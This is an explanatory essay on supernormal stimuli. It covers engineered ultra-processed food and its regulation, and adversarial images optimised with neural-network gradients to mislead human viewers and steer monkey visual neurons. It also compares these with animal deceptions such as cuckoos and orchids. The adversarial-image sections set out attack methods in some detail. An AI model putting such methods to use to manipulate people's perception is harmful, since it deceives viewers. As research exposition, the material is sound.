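### Is engineered food a supernormal stimulus?

Hall and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that companies have engineered ultra-processed food to have "supernormal appetitive properties". Testing this claim requires specifying which response should be stronger to ultra-processed food than to natural food.

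People's ratings of how much they like the food, the obvious measure, give the claim little support. In Hall's first trial, people rated the ultra-processed meals only 4.8 points out of 100 more pleasant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a true difference of about 11 points, so they do not show that the diets tasted equally good, but even a preference of that size is hardly comparable to the gull chick's preference for a striped red rod. People in the UPDATE trial preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed diet but did not rate it higher overall.

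A 2018 experiment gives the claim better support. Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked people to bid for snacks high in fat, carbohydrate or both. People bid more per calorie for snacks high in both than for equally liked snacks high in only one, and the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, responded more strongly. Few natural foods other than milk contain much of both, so human ancestors rarely ate the combination. This fits Staddon's idea that selection leaves an evaluator unreliable on rare inputs. But cake and buttered bread also combine fat and carbohydrate, so a home cook can make this stimulus without an industrial search.

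The psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues turned the idea of special combinations into a definition in 2019. A food is hyper-palatable if it meets any of these conditions:

- More than 25 per cent of its calories come from fat, and it is at least 0.30 per cent sodium by weight.
- More than 20 per cent of its calories come from fat and more than 20 per cent from sugar.
- More than 40 per cent of its calories come from carbohydrate, and it is at least 0.20 per cent sodium by weight.

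The American consumer group CSPI gives bacon, ice cream and pretzels as examples of hyper-palatable foods. By the definition Fazzino's team developed, 62 per cent of the foods in an American government database were hyper-palatable. The team derived its limits from foods that other researchers had described as hyper-palatable, and did not test whether people overeat foods just above the limits but not those just below. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* explains that a formula makes it easier to compare many products, whereas ratings reflect what people perceive but cover few products at a time. The formula is also a poor test of whether food was industrially designed, since even the minimally processed diet in Hall's second trial got 53 per cent of its calories from hyper-palatable food.

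Fazzino's team later used the definition to study brands that the tobacco companies Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds had owned. Between 1988 and 2001, tobacco-owned foods were 29 per cent more likely than other foods to be hyper-palatable because of their fat and sodium, and 80 per cent more likely because of their carbohydrate and sodium. By 2018 such foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. The tobacco companies may have changed the recipes, or they may have bought brands that already sold salty snacks. The similarity in 2018 suggests that other companies either copied them or found the same recipes independently.

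Measured by calories eaten, some ultra-processed diets draw a stronger response than natural food. But energy density and texture seem to explain most of the excess, largely because they let people take in more calories before the slow satiety system responds. In this respect, engineered food looks less like Tinbergen's red rod, which provoked more pecking. Foods that combine fat and carbohydrate are more like the rod, because people are willing to pay more for the food itself.

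Outside the laboratory, price and availability add to the effect. In 2019, the ingredients for a week of Hall's ultra-processed meals, at 2,000 calories a day, cost $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that American farms grow about 15,000 calories of wheat, soya, maize and rice per person per day. Some of this surplus can be turned into cheap ingredients. The ward trials show that people can overeat without the incentive of low prices, but they cannot show how much low prices have contributed to the rise in obesity.

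### Disputes over addiction and the category

Ashley Gearhardt, who co-wrote the comparison with tobacco, also helped develop a questionnaire that applies the criteria for drug dependence to food. Its questions cover symptoms such as cravings and failed attempts to cut down. According to a 2023 analysis by Gearhardt and others, about 14 per cent of adults meet its threshold for food addiction. The condition is not listed in psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual.

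The questionnaire can identify people who struggle with food, but it cannot show that a substance in the food is the cause. The brain evidence is also mixed. In a brain-imaging experiment that Dolan describes, an ultra-processed milkshake produced no statistically significant average surge of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. This counts against a simple comparison with drugs that reliably cause such a surge, but it does not rule out compulsive eating through another mechanism.

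Another objection concerns the ultra-processed category itself. The University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) summarises a *Science* article in which Faidon Magkos, Ciarán Forde and Eric Robinson reviewed five trials. They found only weak support for an effect of ultra-processing separate from soft texture, high calorie density, saturated fat, salt and low fibre. They want policy to focus on foods that are poor in nutrients, dense in calories and quick to eat.

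In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods*, Jules Griffin of the University of Aberdeen said that soft texture is one proposed explanation for why people overeat ultra-processed foods. Griffin also pointed to large population studies in which disease risk remains after adjusting for nutrients. Gunter Kuhnle of the University of Reading countered that the category combines soft drinks with wholegrain bread and yoghurt, and that a home-baked cake can be just as dense. Kuhnle declared past research funding from the confectionery company Mars.

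The Consumer Brands Association, the industry's American trade group, says that "ultra-processed food" has no agreed scientific definition. The industry has a commercial reason to object, but the objection still has merit. The trials with matched density or varied texture suggest that a company could make an ultra-processed diet much harder to overeat while still using factories and additives. The category may still help shoppers if most products in it are dense and soft.

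A few findings point to effects that neither density nor texture explains. The 2026 trial that Dolan reports compared two meals, matched on a dozen nutritional measures, in 57 healthy-weight adults. The ultra-processed meal caused a larger rise in insulin, although people liked both meals equally and bid similar amounts for them. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) argues for shifting attention from taste to such metabolic effects. A single meal cannot show whether the extra insulin makes people eat more later. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a closer test, in which young adults ate matched diets for two weeks and then ate freely from a buffet. On average, they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet.

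### Labels, taxes and lawsuits

Labels give people information that taste does not provide. In 2016 Chile began to require black warning signs on packaged food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, and also restricted advertising to children. Purchases of drinks with warnings fell by about 24 per cent, though the study design cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the advertising rules.

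Taxes can change what companies search for. In 2018 Britain introduced a levy on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. By early 2019 about 15 per cent of drinks were above that level, compared with the 49 per cent expected without the levy. Many manufacturers reduced sugar to just below the threshold, which is why the government plans to lower it to 4.5 grams in 2028. The threshold is a proxy for health, and companies can search for recipes that meet it as they once searched for the bliss point.

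In the United States, most proposals were still at an early stage in March 2026. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Food Wars and the Courts Part II* (2026), federal guidelines told people to avoid highly processed food and some states had begun to restrict it in schools. Bills in Congress would require warning labels. David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, had asked the agency to stop treating certain refined carbohydrates as generally safe.

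Plaintiffs have so far found it hard to prove that particular products caused their illnesses. *‘Woefully deficient’ case over UPFs again refused by Phila. judge* (O’Brien, 2026) reports that a Philadelphia judge again rejected a suit that compared the food industry with tobacco companies. *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes a ruling that a correlation between ultra-processed food and childhood disease does not establish causation. The feeding trials alone would not supply this proof, because they measured weeks of eating rather than years of illness from one company's products.

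In December 2025, San Francisco sued ten food companies for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025), which opposes the suit, summarises the city's claim that companies design food to be "cheap, colorful, flavorful, and addictive". By August 2026, the city had succeeded in keeping the case in state court (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*). Lawsuits over ultra-processed food and zero-sugar labels were still increasing in November (Zimmerman, 2026, *The food health and ingredient claims driving lawsuits*).

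### Drugs that change the evaluator

GLP-1 drugs change how people respond to food, rather than the food itself. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and it normally breaks down within minutes. Drugs such as semaglutide mimic it but last for days. They act on parts of the brain that control appetite, and they can make the stomach empty more slowly, so people feel full sooner and for longer.

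In a small trial published in 2017, people with obesity ate about 24 per cent fewer calories after 12 weeks on semaglutide than after 12 weeks on a placebo. They also reported fewer cravings and less desire for fatty food. In a larger trial published in 2021, 1,961 adults received semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Average weight fell by 14.9 per cent with the drug and by 2.4 per cent with the placebo.

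These drugs work against many foods at once, including products that no regulator has examined. But they also reduce appetite for ordinary food and often cause nausea. They do not permanently change the evaluator either. A follow-up of some participants from the 2021 trial found that they regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping treatment.

In late 2025, a poll by the health research organisation KFF found that about one in eight American adults was taking a GLP-1 drug. That December, American regulators approved the first GLP-1 pill for weight loss, an alternative to injections. Researchers at Cornell University found that households spent about 5 per cent less on groceries within six months of a member starting one of the drugs, and that spending on calorie-dense snacks fell especially sharply.

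Food companies can search again for products that appeal to people with different appetites. In 2024 Nestlé announced a line of frozen meals with small portions and extra protein for people taking GLP-1 drugs.

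## Images optimised to mislead human viewers

Food companies pay people to taste new recipes because nobody can calculate from a recipe how much people will like it. Vision researchers can more conveniently use neural networks in place of people, because the networks often put photographs in the same categories as people do, and researchers can calculate how changing any pixel would affect a network's classification. Here V is how readily a viewer assigns an image to a category, such as "dog", and U is whether the original photograph shows a dog.

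### Following the gradient

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. On most screens, each value ranges from 0 to 255. To make a network classify a photograph of a cat as a dog, a program calculates the gradient of the network's "dog" score and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the score. It then repeats the process on the altered image. A limit on how far each value can end up from where it started, such as 32 levels, keeps the image close to the original.

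Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose, to simplify, that moving any one value by one level raises or lowers the score by 0.0001. If the program moves every value by two levels in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.0002, or about 30. If it picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.0002, or about 0.08. Following the gradient is nearly 400 times as effective as adding random noise of the same size, so a network can cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool.

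Some researchers limit the largest change to any single value, as in this example. Others limit the L2 distance, a measure of the total change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each change expressed as a fraction of the full range. At this image size, an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two photographs at about 130.

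### Ten networks and a simulated eye

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgement, so in 2018 Elsayed and colleagues optimised images to fool several neural networks instead. Such images are more likely to fool another network as well, an effect called transfer, and the team hoped it would extend to human vision.

Their surrogate combined ten networks of six designs. They placed a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. They altered each image by following the gradient of the combined score, changing no pixel value by more than 32 levels, and kept the result only if it fooled all ten networks. People could see the alterations, but given enough time they would still usually name the original object.

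The researchers then tested 38 people, who had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted processing. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect would show up in their error rate. Brief viewing also leaves less time for later stages of vision to send signals back to earlier ones. The networks had no such feedback, so brief viewing probably made human vision more like theirs.

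A pattern of coloured noise might cause errors just by making a picture harder to see. To test this, the researchers also turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern contained the same amount of noise, but its details no longer lined up with the animal or vegetable in the picture. Flipped patterns changed the answers of two further networks in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, whereas unflipped patterns fooled them 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

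People also made more errors with the unflipped patterns than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what seems to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped patterns. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the unflipped patterns.

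Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which both available answers were wrong, to test whether the patterns pushed people towards a particular category or just caused more errors. A person might see an aeroplane with a pattern designed to suggest a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted category more often than chance. The bias was clear only in their quick answers.

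The flipped patterns are a good but imperfect control, because an unflipped pattern may hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped pattern covers other parts. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave another 50 people unlimited time to sort the cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5 per cent with the unflipped patterns and 8.9 per cent with the flipped ones. They accept that hidden details could explain some of the original effect. The aeroplane trials are harder to explain this way, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

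Elsayed and colleagues could not tell why people with more time were so hard to fool. Slower vision might be more robust, perhaps because of its feedback signals. Or it might be just as easy to fool, but with images that the researchers could not find using these ten networks.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Around the same time, other psychologists, Zhou and Firestone (2019), asked in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* whether people can tell how a network has labelled a misleading image. They used images that other researchers had made to fool machines rather than people. Some were abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants guessed which of two labels the network had given each image. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

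People did nearly as well when asked "What is this?" and given 48 labels to choose from. Nine in ten participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Even with images that looked like television static, 81 per cent did so.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed how much these results mean. They argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. Once they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

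Even if the original figures are right, Zhou and Firestone's participants were not misled. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be a dog. Unlike a person, a network that must choose a label cannot make that distinction. High agreement shows that people and networks respond to some of the same features, so transfer might work, but it does not show that anyone mistook the images for real objects.

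### Small changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked to choose the more cat-like image, and in others the more truck-like one. Neither image looked much like a cat, and both showed the same omelette, so people could not base their choice on the omelette.

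With changes of at most two levels out of 255, people's choices matched the networks' predictions 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 85.3 per cent for a network that was not used to make the images. Averaged over limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, people's choices were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. The sample of 389 participants was large enough to be confident that the effect was real. The result is also hard to attribute to one image being clearer or more distorted, because the question changed while the images stayed the same.

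Most people would probably not notice the smallest of these changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that, in images made to fool machines, observers did poorly at spotting small alterations but detected over 80 per cent of those that reached 8 levels.

With an effect of 2 percentage points, 1,000 choices would split 520 to 480 instead of 500 to 500. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a weak influence could still matter if someone applied it automatically to a very large audience. But the experiment removed nearly everything else that could guide a choice. When people classified a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. Both this team and Elsayed's raise the possibility of making a politician's face look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

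The choice of surrogate also affected the result. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images from two types of network that classified photographs about equally well. One type processes small neighbouring patches of an image, and the other can directly relate distant parts of it. When people saw an image from each, they more often chose the one from the second type as more like the target. The second type's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and it relied somewhat more on shape, as people do.

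### Networks trained to resist

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo obtained far larger effects by using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. During adversarial training, a program repeatedly alters the training images to fool the network, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. It can no longer rely on faint patterns that are easy to change, so an attacker has to alter the features it still uses, which are more often features that people use too.

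The researchers altered photographs from nine animal categories by following the gradient of such a network, up to an L2 distance of 30. People saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories. About 90 per cent of their answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Altering images with an ordinary network, under the same limit, had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal.

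An L2 distance of 30 means that each colour value typically changes by about 20 levels. The table compares this with the other experiments.

| Experiment | Change to each colour value | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, two categories | Up to 32 levels | 63–71 ms | Error rate 4–9 points higher than with flipped patterns |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat or dog | Up to 32 levels | Unlimited | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with flipped patterns |
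| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs of images | Up to 2 levels | Unlimited | 52% chose the predicted image (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, any other category | Typically 20 levels | 200 ms | About 90% left the original category |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, chosen category | Typically 20 levels | 200 ms | 60% chose the target (chance 11%) |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the size of the image changes cannot explain why the robust networks were so much more effective. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels and shifted the error rate by a few points. The quality of the surrogate is a more likely explanation, since Gaziv's team found that changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect under identical conditions.

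The effect was also much the same whether people viewed the images for 100 milliseconds or 800, which is longer than they usually look at one spot. This counts against the idea that such images stop misleading people whenever there is time for feedback signals to arrive. At least part of the resistance Elsayed and colleagues observed seems to have come from their surrogate being weak.

An adversarially trained network that had been trained against larger changes produced images that disrupted people's answers less for the same L2 distance, and one trained against smaller changes also did worse. Disrupting people's answers still took about twice as much change as disrupting those of a second robust network. The review *Foveation* (2026) offers a clue to why robust networks work as surrogates. It describes experiments in which images from these networks caused the same kinds of recognition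 errors as images that imitate cluttered, imprecise peripheral vision.

### Where the surrogates go wrong

Robust networks also make errors that people don't, and an optimiser can find those instead of errors that people share. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two robust networks disagreed, such as one that the first confidently called a lion and the second a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the same two categories.

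The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, rather than gradients, to adjust the list of numbers that an image generator network turned into a picture. Each generation contained 22 candidates and a run could last 500 generations, so one run might score 11,000 images. Searching without gradients is therefore feasible if the surrogate takes little compute to run.

On these images, the four networks agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority answer among other people predicted a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time. The networks did no better on images that people found easy.

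The chance-level figure is less damning than it sounds, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers. Whenever one agreed with a person, the other did not, so their average agreement had to be 50 per cent. The informative result is that people did not consistently side with any one network.

A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They predicted human judgements, but less well than another person would, agreeing with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, whereas two people agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks that scored better on standard tests of robustness agreed with people no more often.

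Reznik and colleagues' results are compatible with the strong effects Gaziv's team found. An image that fools one robust network often changes what people see too. But some high-scoring images exploit quirks of one network, as some of the evolved motion illusions did, and only tests on people can identify these images.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a method for making images that fall between a network's categories and that people tend to disagree about. The researchers then adjusted the networks to match human judgements better and used them to design images intended to steer people's decisions. A network fitted to one person could in principle be used to exploit errors that other people do not make.

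### Driving neurons in monkeys

Researchers can record directly from a monkey's visual system to check whether an image affects particular cells as predicted. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from V4, an area midway through the brain's system for recognising objects. They used a neural network to design images that would activate chosen recording sites, each of which picks up the activity of one or a few neurons. They could control sites independently, though not perfectly, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image.

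*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes data from experiments of this kind. The researchers recorded activity in V4 while three macaques viewed 640 fairly natural pictures, fitted a model to each recording site, and then generated patterns that the model predicted would produce very high activity. Such a pattern, like Tinbergen's red rod, may resemble nothing the animal normally meets, but the researchers could test most of their candidates on a computer, which Tinbergen could not do.

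Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, studied the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system whose neurons help to identify objects. Each recording site responds more to some categories of picture than to others. The researchers took pictures from categories that a site responded to weakly and altered them by an L2 distance of 10, about a thirteenth of the typical distance between photographs. The 17 sites then fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from the categories they normally responded to most strongly. The altered pictures usually did not look as if they belonged to those categories.

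Sites responded even to image changes with an L2 distance of 1, which is less than the distance produced by turning a single pixel from black to white. They were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the search used an imperfect model of the sites and could have missed more effective changes.

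Guo and colleagues improved that model over six days by showing the animal altered pictures, recording the responses, and refitting the model overnight. Between the second day and the sixth, the smallest changes became 2.7 times as effective. Random noise had much less effect, as expected if only a few of the possible directions of change affect a neuron's response.

Feedback from a neuron can also replace the surrogate. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, an evolutionary algorithm scored each picture by a neuron's firing rate, then proposed new pictures, without needing a model of the neuron. The method requires electrodes in the brain. It could test about four pictures a second, and its speed depends on how fast the animal can view them.

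In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change activity at some neural sites without affecting their neighbours. They recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs from about ten sites at a time, then fitted a robust network to those sites overnight. The next day they showed new photographs with almost invisible changes. Activity typically shifted in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, whose whole range spans about four. The unintended shifts were much smaller. By choosing a series of targets, the team could make the changes in activity form a recognisable picture of their university's logo.

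The model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. It may have been a poor model of monkey vision in general, or the fit to each animal may have been inaccurate. In a simulation that replaced the monkey with units from the model itself, fitting errors alone reduced precision to a fifth of what the model predicted, even with a very large number of training images.

These results do not establish that the monkeys saw something different, because Gaziv and Goulding's team did not test perception or behaviour. The team suggests that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same visible scene. Evidence from human brains is even more indirect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used models fitted to human brain scans to test changes too small for people to see, and notes that their effect on a real brain is unknown.

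### Has the viewer made a mistake?

If someone alters a photograph of a dog until it looks like a frog, a person who calls it a frog may be describing the new image correctly. A painter could make the same change, and few people would call the result an exploit of human vision.

A small numerical change to an image can alter what people see in it. Closing the open side of a handwritten 3, for example, changes few pixels but turns it into an 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal demonstration with two images, in which an audience chose from a few categories. One image was a photograph of a house, altered by at most 8 levels, and most people called it a road, as the network did. This result makes it unsafe to assume, as many researchers do, that changes of that size cannot alter what a person sees.

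Elsayed and colleagues answer the objection by relying on the judgement of viewers who have more time. If someone who looks carefully still sees a spider, the image still shows a spider, and the hurried viewer who answered "snake" was wrong. This works for their images because careful viewers usually did see the original object. They acknowledge that judging an image that also fooled careful viewers would require another standard.

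Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's images are of that kind, or close to it, since looking for 800 milliseconds did not help. Whether the viewer is wrong about them depends on what the viewer is judging. Someone asked what the image looks like may be right to answer "frog", but someone who relies on it as a record of what was in front of the camera will be wrong, as with any edited photograph. The 90 per cent figure therefore measures how completely a limited change can transform a picture, rather than the rate of visual error.

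The objection that the altered images simply show something else has little force against Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes. A picture of an omelette altered by two levels still shows an omelette, and its resemblance to a cat should not depend on noise that people can barely see. But these changes also produce the weakest effect in the table. So far, the images that influence people most are also the most open to this objection.

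### What a screen allows

All the experiments with human viewers showed the images on screens, so the experimenter was almost an input-space attacker. In the tests that showed images most briefly, the experimenter also fixed the viewer's distance from the screen and when the image appeared and disappeared.

Much of that control disappears when the image becomes a physical object. Zhou and Firestone note that a slight rotation or change of scale usually makes the finest adversarial patterns fail, even on machines. In a well-known case, a network misclassifies a panda as a gibbon because of changes too small to alter any value that an ordinary monitor displays, so a printer would not reproduce them and a person would not see them.

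A designer can instead look for a pattern that works on average over many angles, distances and kinds of lighting. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues used this approach to design solid objects that networks misclassify from many viewpoints, such as an orange that a network might label a power drill. Zhou and Firestone showed people computer renderings of objects like these, and people guessed the machine's label more often than chance for 78 per cent of them. But guessing that a machine would label an orange a drill is very different from mistaking the orange for a drill. A person near the real object could also pick it up or look from another side, as visitors to an Ames room can when they leave the peephole.

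Altering a live scene without touching the objects in it would require changing the light on its way to the eye. Gaziv and Goulding's team suggest using augmented reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view. Their model predicted that no single pattern would work on every scene, so the glasses would need a new pattern for each one. In the 2023 experiments, one graphics processor took up to five minutes to make 100 images, or three seconds each on average. The eyes move to a new spot about five times a second, so the wearer would look at about fifteen places in that time.

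Faster methods could shorten that delay. The delay hardly matters on a screen, because whoever supplies a photograph or recorded video can spend hours altering it before anyone sees it.

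## How the exploits were found and what limited them

A program can test thousands of versions of a photograph on a neural network before anyone sees one, whereas a *Portia* spider has to test each signal on the animal it is hunting. The table lists such differences for all seven cases. The experiments measured effects in different ways, so the effects cannot be placed on a single scale.

| Case | Searcher | Feedback | Trials | Control over the input | Effect | What contained it |
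|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull models | Tinbergen, Baerends and later experimenters | Pecks and egg retrievals | About 200 dummy eggs, plus the model heads | The whole object, within what card, paint and glass allow | Red rod drew 9 to 101 per cent more pecks than a card head | Features that fail when overdone |
| Cuckoos and cowbirds | Natural selection, plus trial and error by some chicks | Which chicks survive, and how much food arrives | Every chick over millions of years | The parasite's own egg, mouth and voice | One cuckoo chick gets about as much food as a warbler brood | Egg rejection, and the need to keep hosts working |
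| Deceptive orchids | Natural selection | Pollen carried and seeds set | Every flower over many generations | The flower's scent, shape and colour | Up to five visits to the orchid's scent for each visit to a local female's, when males could choose | Males' memory for scents and places |
| *Portia* | One spider, with some inherited signals | The victim's movements | Uncounted, within one hunt | Much of what the victim feels through its web | Catches spiders up to twice its size | Alarm and counter-attack |
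| Illusions | Artists, scientists and programs | Their own eyes, equations and networks | From one calculation to perhaps thousands of images | A picture or object, and sometimes the viewer's position | Müller-Lyer line had to be 28 per cent longer to look equal; Ames room produced 72 per cent of a complete illusion | Free movement or measurement |
| Engineered food | Companies | Tasters' ratings and sales | 61 recipes and 3,904 tastings for one drink | Recipe, texture and packaging | About 500 extra calories a day | Fullness, production costs, taxes and drugs |
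| Altered images | Researchers and their programs | Gradients from networks, then tests on people | Many calculations on networks, few trials on people | Every pixel, within a set limit | From 52 per cent choosing the predicted image (chance 50) to 60 per cent choosing the target category (chance 11) | Differences between networks and people |

Natural selection is blind and slow, and each chick or flower provides only a crude result, but the process can continue for millions of years. Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism*, used DNA to estimate when some birds began to depend entirely on other species to raise their young. Their estimates are 1.6 to 4.5 million years ago for cowbirds and more than 30 million years ago for two of the three parasitic cuckoo lineages.

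*Portia* tests its signals on the prey itself, and food companies test their products on customers or people much like them. These tests give accurate results, but a failed signal may alarm the target, and repeated tests can dull its response. People who alter images avoid these problems by following the gradients of a surrogate model, but they risk finding errors that the model makes and people do not.

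### Does more control bring a larger effect?

The effects in the table do not rise with control over the input, even though an attacker who can change the input directly can do at least as well as one whose search is constrained. A cuckoo chick controls one mouth and one voice, and its hosts lose their whole brood, while researchers who could change every pixel by up to two levels shifted people's choices by 2 percentage points.

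The size of an effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so this is not good evidence against the expectation. A cuckoo chick's signal looks unremarkable next to a whole brood's but very strong next to a single warbler chick's. It also matters whether the target has a choice. When Ross-Smith showed gull chicks one model at a time, white stripes raised pecking by a factor of 1.6, but a striped card got nearly 12 times as many pecks as a plain one beside it.

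Comparisons within a single case are more informative. In the Ames room, the average error shrank to about an eighth as viewers gained the freedom to move, so the illusion depended heavily on controlling the viewer's position. With altered images, however, replacing an ordinary network with a robust one greatly increased the effect while control stayed the same. Control limits what a searcher can achieve, but how close the searcher gets to that limit may depend more on how well it can predict the target's response.

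### The failures nobody sees

All seven cases are exploits that worked. A parasitic lineage whose chicks could not get enough food would have died out, and companies seldom publish recipes that tasters disliked. Judging how often such exploits succeed from these successes alone would be survivorship bias.

Brood parasites leave a partial record of their failures, since ornithologists can find their eggs in nests where no parasite will fledge. *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds* (Folk, 2025) reports that observers have found eggs of the common cuckoo and the brown-headed cowbird in the nests of roughly 280 species each. The cuckoo regularly uses only about 30 of these species (11 per cent) and the cowbird about 50 (18 per cent). These percentages are not success rates, because some of the other species may occasionally raise a parasite, but they suggest that even a well-adapted parasite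 often lays in nests that are of little use to it.

Another way to correct for survivorship is to count the species that use an exploit. About 100 bird species, or 1 per cent, are obligate brood parasites, meaning that they never raise their own young. However, Carroll and colleagues count only seven independent origins of this behaviour, and by Folk's figures more than half of the species belong to one lineage of cuckoos. The black-headed duck of South America is the only species in its lineage.

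Even the number of origins is weak evidence of how hard the exploit is to find. Birds of many species that normally raise their own young occasionally lay an egg in another bird's nest, and Folk describes this as common among waterfowl, so the first step seems easy to find. Species rarely give up nesting altogether. Lyon, Carminati and colleagues (2022), in *Did extreme nest predation favor the evolution of obligate brood parasitism*, expect this only where laying every egg in other birds' nests leads to more surviving offspring over a lifetime than nesting or a mixture of the two.

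Suppose a nesting bird lays four eggs a year and two of them produce adults. A parasite whose eggs succeed only 20 per cent of the time must lay more than ten a year to do better. A species that could lay twelve would therefore gain by giving up its nest, while one that could lay only eight would lose, even if their hosts were equally easy to fool.

The black-headed duck has less to gain from avoiding parental work, because its ducklings feed themselves and leave the host soon after hatching. Lyon and colleagues suspected that it gains protection from predators instead. They put painted chicken eggs in 40 unguarded artificial nests on Argentine marshes, and within about a week predators had taken at least one egg from every nest. Twenty similar nests inside a gull colony lost almost no eggs, and experimental eggs also survived well in the nests of the duck's three main hosts, which attack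 predators. The researchers could not measure how the ducks would fare in their own nests, since they never build any. But the results suggest that parasitism benefits this duck because of where it lives and which birds nest nearby.

Deception is far more common among orchids. *Beyond the various contrivances by which orchids are pollinated* (Ackerman, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) compiles records for 2,921 species, about a tenth of the family. The records show how 2,063 of these attract pollinators, and 46 per cent of those offer no reward. Most of the deceivers attract insects looking for food, while roughly a sixth of the 2,063 species attract males looking for mates. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* (Francisco and Ascensão, 2024) repeats an older estimate that a third of all orchids deceive.

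These shares depend on where botanists have looked and how they define a species. The database covers 51 per cent of Europe's orchids, many of which deceive males, but only 8 per cent of those in South America and Mexico. The bee orchids, *Ophrys*, make up 55 per cent of the sexually deceptive species with pollinator records, and botanists divide them into between 10 and 353 species. Counting them as ten would reduce the share of orchids that deceive males from about a sixth to about a tenth. The true share could also be higher. The tropical genus *Lepanthes* has 1,158 species, and all ten whose pollinators botanists have identified deceive male gnats.

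Deception is common among orchids even though it works less well than a reward. Rewardless species have an average pollination rate of 20.7 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent for species that offer rewards. All else being equal, a plant that stopped making nectar and saw its rate fall by this much would need 1.8 times as many flowers, or seeds that each added 1.8 times as much to its fitness, to make up the loss. *Unidirectional transitions in nectar gain and loss* cites an argument that selection favours rewardless flowers where pollinators are common and nectar where pollinators are scarce.

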